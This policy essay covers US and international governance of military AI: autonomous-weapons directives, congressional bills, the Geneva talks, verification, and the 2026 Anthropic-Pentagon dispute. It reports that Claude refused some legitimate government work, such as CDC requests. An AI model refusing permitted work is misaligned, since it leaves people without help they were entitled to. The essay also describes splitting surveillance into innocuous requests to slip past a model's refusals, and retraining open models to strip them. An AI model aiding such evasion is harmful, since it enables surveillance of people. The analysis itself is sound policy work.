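Many weapons do not need senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or uncrewed vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment, such as jamming, are also exempt.

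The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what the directive counts as a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but tanks in general and tanks of one model do not. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator sends it after a tank column she has seen on her screen. If she sends the same drone to look for any tank within ten kilometres, it is autonomous, and three senior officials should have approved it first. A weapon with both modes still requires this review. But the classification depends on how the developers intend the weapon to function, and the difference between the modes may be a small change in software.

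The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or any system that is not a weapon. Most decision-support software probably belongs in the last category, although a program that proposes hundreds of targets a day may affect who dies more than a drone's guidance does.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive doesn't define urgent need or say when a waiver ends. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic criticised this provision and the lack of transparency around it. The waiver does not remove the requirement that a weapon allow for human judgment, but fewer people will have checked that the weapon meets it. Human Rights Watch (2023) was also concerned about exports, because the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon that leaves the country. Under the directive,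 such sales go through the department's existing process for arms transfers.

### The order to rewrite it

*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. That is correct, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the department must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change and report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

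Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who must approve each weapon before development. In May 2026 he told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and, according to The Cipher Brief, gave two examples. The military wants machines that search for mines by themselves in the Strait of Hormuz, and interceptors in space that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys. He argued that the policy should distinguish between autonomous systems by their level of risk and change more often.

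His examples support a faster review more than a weaker standard. The directive already excludes an unarmed machine that only looks for mines. A space interceptor probably needs senior review, because the exemption for missile defence covers local defence and an interceptor in orbit may be protecting a whole continent. But the review takes place years before any launch, so it would not use any of the 90 seconds.

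President Trump ordered the rewrite on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have told the committees and published nothing. The lack of a published version is weak evidence that it missed the deadline, since the department did not publish the targeting doctrine it revised in April.

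The memorandum does not mention the standard of human judgment or tell the department to keep it. It requires the updated directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and that they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that attacks by itself while a supervisor watches could meet that definition. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

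The memorandum's emphasis on the chain of command is a partial safeguard, since it would rule out a weapon that secretly obeys its manufacturer or a rebellious general. It does less to constrain the president, who is at the top of the chain. The memorandum defines the chain as the line of authority used "to accomplish a lawful objective", which lawyers could cite if he ordered a crime. But the memorandum also says that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

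### The Senate committee's text

A statute would be harder to change. In May and June 2026, five senators introduced bills on military AI, which Just Security counts among Congress's first serious attempts to set safeguards for the technology. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a version of these proposals in its draft of the annual defence authorisation act, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), most of the language came from a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted this language, and the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

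The text would write the existing review process into law and require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the directive mostly requires designs that make such judgment possible. A provision by Senator Mark Kelly uses a second phrase, "ultimate human responsibility". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the provision as a way to keep people in authority over lethal force. Responsibility is a weaker idea than control, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon she cannot stop.

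The committee also specified that systems would have to allow supervision by a human operator, who must receive adequate monitoring data and be able to intervene or end an attack. Systems would need fail-safe mechanisms that let a person take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. These records would help investigators with the questions of knowledge and intent that make a machine's attack hard to prosecute.

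A strict reading of these requirements would exclude a drone that searches for targets while out of radio contact, because nobody could supervise it or take over. Resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy, so the Pentagon would probably argue that a timer or a geographical limit is a sufficient way to end an attack. The Pentagon would be the first to interpret the requirements, and few outsiders could challenge its interpretation in court. Systems would also have to comply with "Department of Defense policy", which the Pentagon can change whenever it wants.

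The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to confirm that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, but the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the law could require thorough tests that the office lacks the staff to run. The department would also have to keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they can reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

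The analyst Tsotniashvili argues in Small Wars Journal (2026) that writing the directive into law is necessary but not sufficient. He wants more detail, so that oversight is "meaningful rather than ceremonial", and warns that without accountability the provision might preserve only the appearance of human control. The provision would let an operator stop an attack, but it may not ensure enough time to decide. The Arms Control Association's account of the text mentions no minimum period for review and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise.

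The committee was also less specific about surveillance than other Democratic senators were in their bills. Elissa Slotkin's proposal, as summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would forbid the department to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a legal basis specific to the individual, or solely because of constitutionally protected activities such as attending a protest. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar the department from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Adam Schiff's would restrict AI in mass surveillance and protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo.

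This omission matters because a ruler has to find his opponents before he can use force against them. Under the committee's text, a military unit that used AI to identify protest organisers from purchased phone data would face little more than the existing, disputed limits on using troops at home. Slotkin's clause would explicitly forbid this. But her bill covers only the Department of Defense, so an interior ministry or border agency could carry out the same search.

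The House armed services committee wanted the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which would bring in some of the decision-support software the directive now leaves out. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". But the department would still write the new rules and could later repeal them, unless Congress also specified their content. The bill the House passed in July includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate committee wants an incident repository too, so this is probably the easiest part for the two houses to agree on.

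Congress had not passed a final act by early December, so none of this is law. The obstacles have little to do with autonomous weapons. Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's bill in July because of the war with Iran and the size of the budget. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) explains that the House procedure for its bill provided for attaching the bill to a voter-identification measure that the Senate has not been able to pass. In mid-November Senator Tim Kaine expected the act to "get resolved at the same time" as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

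If the bills expire on 3 January, Congress could quickly reintroduce the text. Greenberg Traurig notes that Reed, who co-wrote the bill it came from, is in line to chair the Senate committee in the new Congress. The president could still veto any bill that passes.

### Nuclear launch

The Senate committee's text contains one absolute ban, which would bar the department from using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed a similar law in 2023. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) lists nuclear launch first among three uses of AI that her bill would prohibit, on the grounds that some command decisions are too consequential for machines.

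Guidance issued with President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security prohibited agencies from removing the human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Less than two years later, in June 2026, a memorandum from President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance" in one sentence. Other policies, some of them secret, may still require the same human involvement. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, also agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement that does not legally bind either country.

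The Senate ban covers the decision but not the information behind it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, Soviet leaders might have ordered an attack based on a machine's error. An AI system that assesses warnings or recommends targets could mislead a president in the same way. Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee's text does not include one.

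Nuclear launch is also the clearest example of human control without democratic control, because an American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. A ban on letting AI decide to launch would prevent a catastrophic malfunction, but it would not limit the president's power.

### China, Russia and Israel

China told UN talks in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Its 2022 working paper distinguished acceptable systems from unacceptable ones, defining an unacceptable system as one that is lethal, operates without any human intervention throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, has indiscriminate effects, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, almost none would be banned, and China could support the ban without giving up any weapon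 that its armed forces are likely to want. For example, a drone that hunts soldiers by itself would be acceptable as long as operators could switch it off.

Russia, whose V2U attack drone is already in use, says existing law is sufficient and has opposed a binding treaty for years. Israel, which makes the Harpy, also considers existing law sufficient. When the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, Russia voted against it, while China and Israel abstained. The resolution mainly asked the secretary-general to collect countries' views.

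### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Most countries that want a treaty favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully or adequately control. The second would regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets, the area they cover and how long they operate.

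The disagreement is mainly about what belongs in the first tier. Limiting it to weapons that are indiscriminate by nature would repeat an existing ban. The Red Cross wants it to include every autonomous weapon that targets people, which would outlaw weapons that armies are now developing. A group of government experts worked on a draft from 2024 until September 2026. Versions from the first two years used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the United States' preferred word, "judgement", with the campaigners', "control".

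In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. That is about five-sixths of the UN's members. The convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the supporters have no say in its decisions.

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. CNA reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Instead, the conference told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument within two years and to recommend whether it should be binding.

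The group can now draft the instrument itself, a small step forward from its 2023 mandate, which was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the possibility of a binding agreement was "still open", according to A News. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

### How one state can block a treaty

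The convention's parties decide by consensus, so in practice a single country can defeat a proposal by formally objecting. A country that opposes a treaty can object to the expert group's report in 2028, to a later proposal to open negotiations, or to the final text. It can also agree to continue only if the others drop a word such as "binding", and they may give in because the talks would otherwise end without an agreement. In November, procedural disputes even prevented the conference from reviewing how countries were carrying out the convention's existing rules.

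A protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so a country that objects would not have to follow it. That country may still prefer to block the protocol, because a treaty makes a weapon look illegitimate, which can affect allies, manufacturers and banks in countries that did join.

One advantage of consensus is that the resulting agreements usually have the support of the main military powers. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had come to rely on them. The United States, Russia and China all joined it. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons is harder to reach because they are already in use and several armies expect to need them.

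The 163 states could pursue a treaty outside the convention. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3 a few days later. A majority there could also adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons, or authorise negotiations in which two-thirds of the participants can decide, but it could not make any country sign.

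### The landmine precedent

Supporters of that route usually point to the ban on anti-personnel mines. In May 1996 the parties to the weapons convention agreed on tighter restrictions but not a ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. They negotiated outside the convention, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and refused American requests for exceptions, including one for Korea. In December 1997, 122 countries signed. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined.

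The treaty worked better than those absences suggest. Its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines in the 25 years after the signing, though it had kept the right to use them.

The comparison with the mine treaty is less encouraging in other respects. By the 1990s many generals considered anti-personnel mines dispensable, whereas autonomous weapons are becoming more useful. Mines had visibly maimed civilians in dozens of countries, while the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system date from July 2026. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew from the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026 as the threat of war grew. Governments that give up autonomous weapons in peacetime may also take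 them back when they feel threatened, and they could do so faster because installing software takes much less time than laying a minefield.

Another advantage of a treaty outside the weapons convention is that it could cover police use of autonomous weapons. The convention applies to wars, including civil wars, but not to riots and other internal disturbances. A new protocol could have a wider scope, but only if every party agreed. The landmine treaty forbids its members to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", which includes use by police at home. Similar wording for autonomous weapons that target people would cover interior ministries, which the Pentagon's directive and the laws of war mostly do not.

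### Inspecting software

Arms control has usually depended on things inspectors can count or detect, such as missiles, bombers and traces of chemicals. But an autonomous drone can have the same airframe, camera, processor and explosive as a remotely piloted one. The difference is software, which the owner can install after an inspection.

Cryptography could solve part of the problem. A government would deposit a digital fingerprint of its approved software, and inspectors would compare it with fingerprints of the software on randomly chosen drones. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single character of the code, but it does not reveal the code. If a country had secretly changed the software on 50 of its 1,000 drones, an inspection of 60 would have a better than 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But the chance falls to zero if technicians can restore the approved version before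 the inspectors arrive and reinstall the altered one afterwards. Inspectors also can't use fingerprints to find drones that a government never declared, or to tell whether the approved software itself attacks without permission.

Inspectors could check hardware instead. A drone with a very weak processor can't recognise targets well, and a weapon whose detonator needs a coded signal from an operator can't attack alone. Such limits are harder to reverse than a software setting. They would also make the weapon useless under jamming, so an army at war would be reluctant to accept them unless it could be sure its enemy had done the same.

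Evidence from attacks may be more useful than inspections. Specialists learned a good deal from the wreckage of the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could require governments to keep sealed records of each attack and show them to investigators after a suspicious strike. A government with something to hide might refuse or claim the records were lost, but other countries could take the refusal into account.

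The difficulty of verification is a better argument against some rules than others. A ban on possessing autonomous software would be almost impossible to check, and a country that obeyed it would have reason to fear one that cheated. A ban on using autonomous weapons against people would be easier to check, because attacks leave bodies, wreckage and witnesses. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach to chemical weapons, banning their use in war but not their possession, and it had no inspectors. Countries have broken it, but most armies that had chemical weapons in the Second World War did not use them on the battlefield, partly because they feared retaliation in kind.

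National rules are easier to verify than international ones, at least in principle. A country will rarely show a rival its source code, but a legislature can require its own armed forces to show theirs to cleared inspectors. These inspectors could also examine drones without notice and compare each attack with the records that the Senate committee's text would require. The people who install the software are the legislature's own citizens, so a law could protect them from dismissal and prosecution for reporting a forbidden update, as Schiff's bill might. They could then tell Congress about changes that inspectors would miss.

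## Suppliers' conditions on military use of their AI

A company that sells AI to the armed forces can set conditions on its use without a statute or treaty. The American company Anthropic did so, and in 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. The dispute is the best available test of whether the people who build military software can limit a government by withholding their consent, as soldiers sometimes have.

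### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter arguing that the company should stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

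The protest changed Google's conduct for several years, but other companies took over the work. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

### Anthropic's contract and its two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public terms, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon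 vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top-secret facility clearance.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services, which extended the same demand to Anthropic's rivals.

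Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the exclusions on different grounds. He did not think Claude could conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. A better model could remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, an objection that would become stronger with a better model.

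### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats do not fit together well, since the second implies that the government needs a model the first treats as too risky to use.

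Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed a formal designation, based on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called the risk unacceptable. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

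### Two lawsuits with different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. One covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the company did not meet the first statute's definition of a risk, and that the government had punished it for its speech. Michael's memo supported the second finding, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

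The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered the 2018 act and in April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

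Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring subversion or deception because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful terms the government dislikes. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* predicts that the ruling will reach further, so that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could be a risk because it can "deny" access.

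The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused the clause. That explains the timing well, but not the breadth of Hegseth's original ban, which would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for its payroll. Lin's explanation, that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, fits the ban better.

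On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

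### What rival suppliers accepted

Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed in February to all lawful uses of its AI in classified work. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic and published some of the terms. These allow use for all lawful purposes but forbid using OpenAI's software to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, which also refers to existing law.

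The clause on weapons gives the Pentagon a good deal of freedom, because the department writes its own policy. If its rewritten directive on autonomous weapons requires less human control, OpenAI's contract may permit more autonomous uses without being amended. OpenAI said it had kept other safeguards, including running the model on cloud servers with its own safety software. Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a message to his staff, but OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the Pentagon's business from his company.

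Press reports in April described a similar agreement with Google for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly stated that neither side intended the AI to be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. Hundreds of Google employees had asked the company to refuse classified work. The Pentagon had lost a supplier in 2018 because of a similar protest.

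The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, who filed it in their personal capacities. Their employers had not sided with Anthropic. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief supporting the company.

One company's refusal has little effect when others will sell. Suppose five companies could each supply a good enough model, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing a certain use. The Pentagon would find a willing supplier about two times in three. If a company that refuses could lose its business with other military contractors, as Hegseth's ban intended, each company's chance of refusing will be lower than 80 percent.

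### How a condition works in practice

A supplier can write a condition into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or keep the model on its own servers so it can cut off the customer's access. It can also withhold the next version.

Anthropic's two exclusions were only contract terms. Lin's order found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Anthropic also sold to the department largely through partners, so another company stood between it and the user. If soldiers had broken the terms on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. Such terms can still have some effect inside the department, because its lawyers have to read the contract and an official who objects to a project can point out that it breaches the terms.

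Training a model to refuse certain uses can work even if the supplier never learns of them, because the refusals are built into the model wherever it is deployed. But the model processes one request at a time, and surveillance can be split into several requests, none of which looks like mass surveillance by itself. For example, a unit that wanted to track the people at a protest could ask the model to clean a table of phone locations, then to match it with a list of addresses, then to summarise each person's week.

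Refusals also block legitimate work. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on the conservative opinion site PJ Media, reports that Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted descriptions of violence. In a better-documented case, described in Lin's order, the commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Anthropic built Claude Gov, its version for national security users, to handle more of this kind of work.

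In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. The evidence before Lin contradicted this. Once a Claude model is on the Pentagon's systems, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it or shut it down. The company also can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. The government later relied instead on the concern that Anthropic might secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a future model. That would be a milder version of the hidden loyalty discussed earlier, but the department and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it.

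A supplier loses most of its control once it hands over a model. Its main remaining power is to refuse to supply the next one. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude allowed 180 days, which suggests officials thought they would need that long to replace it.

A supplier that publishes its model for anyone to download has even less control. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in 2024 Chinese researchers with links to the armed forces described a military tool they had built on a Llama model. Meta then changed its policy to let American national security agencies use Llama. A government with a capable open model can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, without telling anyone.

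### Who should decide

The simplest argument against suppliers' conditions is that voters choose a government to defend the country and can replace it, while nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

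People who welcome Anthropic's refusal might object if a company with different values did the same. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce a court order that let Black students attend a white school. If he had depended on machines instead, a manufacturer that favoured segregation could have forbidden their use for that purpose, and it too would have called its refusal a matter of conscience.

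Anthropic's defenders can answer that refusing to sell something is different from governing. The exclusions applied only to Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to buy other software for surveillance or autonomous weapons, so "veto power" was an exaggeration. The term would be accurate if one company's AI were far better than everyone else's. A supplier's power to refuse is therefore least worrying when the government can easily find a substitute. But a supplier that could stop a president from seizing power could also obstruct one who was acting lawfully.

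How a company refuses also matters. If both sides accept a published exclusion before signing, commanders know what they have bought. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the department could call them in real time to request an exception. If they did, he was right to object, because a company executive would have been deciding about individual operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought such a role beyond its usage policy, and offering exceptions may have been an attempt to compromise.

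The better argument for suppliers' conditions is that agreeing to "all lawful uses" means, in practice, agreeing to whatever the executive branch's lawyers approve, unless a court later disagrees. Existing law leaves a lot of room for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the executive interprets it first, often in secret, as it did with the boat strikes and with purchased phone data. An exclusion such as "no mass surveillance of Americans" applies even if those lawyers consider the surveillance lawful.

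"Mass surveillance" is a vague term, and the government can reply that a company's reading of it is no more neutral than its own. But if Anthropic reads the term too broadly, the Pentagon has to find another supplier, whereas if the government reads "lawful" too broadly, the people under surveillance may never find out.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling also affects machines designed to refuse unlawful orders. Katsas accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might stop Claude from performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. By that reasoning, a manufacturer that trained a drone to refuse attacks on legislators could be designated a supply-chain risk, at least if the department's lawyers had approved the attack. Without a statute requiring such refusals, manufacturers that build them in will probably be taking a legal risk.

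### Withdrawing service during a war

The case against private control is strongest when a company stops providing something that an army is already using. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Musk's company SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet to the coast of Crimea, so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. A foreign businessman thus effectively blocked an attack by an elected government that was defending its country against an invasion and had no other suitable network.

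Microsoft's decision to cut off an Israeli intelligence unit is easier to defend, because the unit had broken an existing rule and Microsoft withdrew only what the rule covered. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In September, during the war in Gaza, the company disabled the services involved while continuing to protect Israel against cyberattacks. But Microsoft learned about the recordings from journalists, and the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere within days of the article.

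A workable rule based on these cases could require a supplier to disclose its conditions before signing and bar it from adding new ones during the contract. A supplier that wanted to leave would have to keep the service running long enough for the customer to switch, perhaps for the six months that Trump allowed the Pentagon. Amodei's offer to help with the transition was close to this last requirement.

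But the notice period would be useless in the worst case, because a president who used AI to hunt for his opponents would need much less than six months. The rule would therefore need an exception that lets a judge suspend a particular use immediately. The supplier would have to bring evidence of misuse, which it can't easily get from a classified network, so officials who report misuse to the court would need legal protection.

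### Whether a statute would settle the quarrel

The best argument on each side supports letting Congress decide. Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" were making public decisions, and Amodei thought that the law had fallen behind the technology. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, such surveillance would not count as "lawful", and Anthropic could accept the Pentagon's clause without giving up that exclusion. The bills that senators introduced in May and June 2026 would do some of this, but none has become law.

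Congress could also decide in the Pentagon's favour by requiring every military supplier to accept all lawful uses. Companies could still decline to sell, unless Congress compelled them. Congress probably has the power to do that in wartime, but a president acting alone has weaker legal authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep a strike from interrupting production, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because no statute authorised the seizure. The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to fill the government's orders first. It is much less clear whether the Act would also let him force a company to supply a product on terms it has rejected, and Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use it.

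A law banning particular uses would not settle who enforces it. The executive would still interpret the law first, and Anthropic would still be unable to see inside a classified network. A supplier's condition would therefore remain useful even if it only repeated the statute, because the department would risk losing the supplier as well as a lawsuit if it broke the law. Congress could protect such conditions by amending the 2018 act so that an openly disclosed restriction does not count as manipulating a product if it forbids only what the law already forbids.
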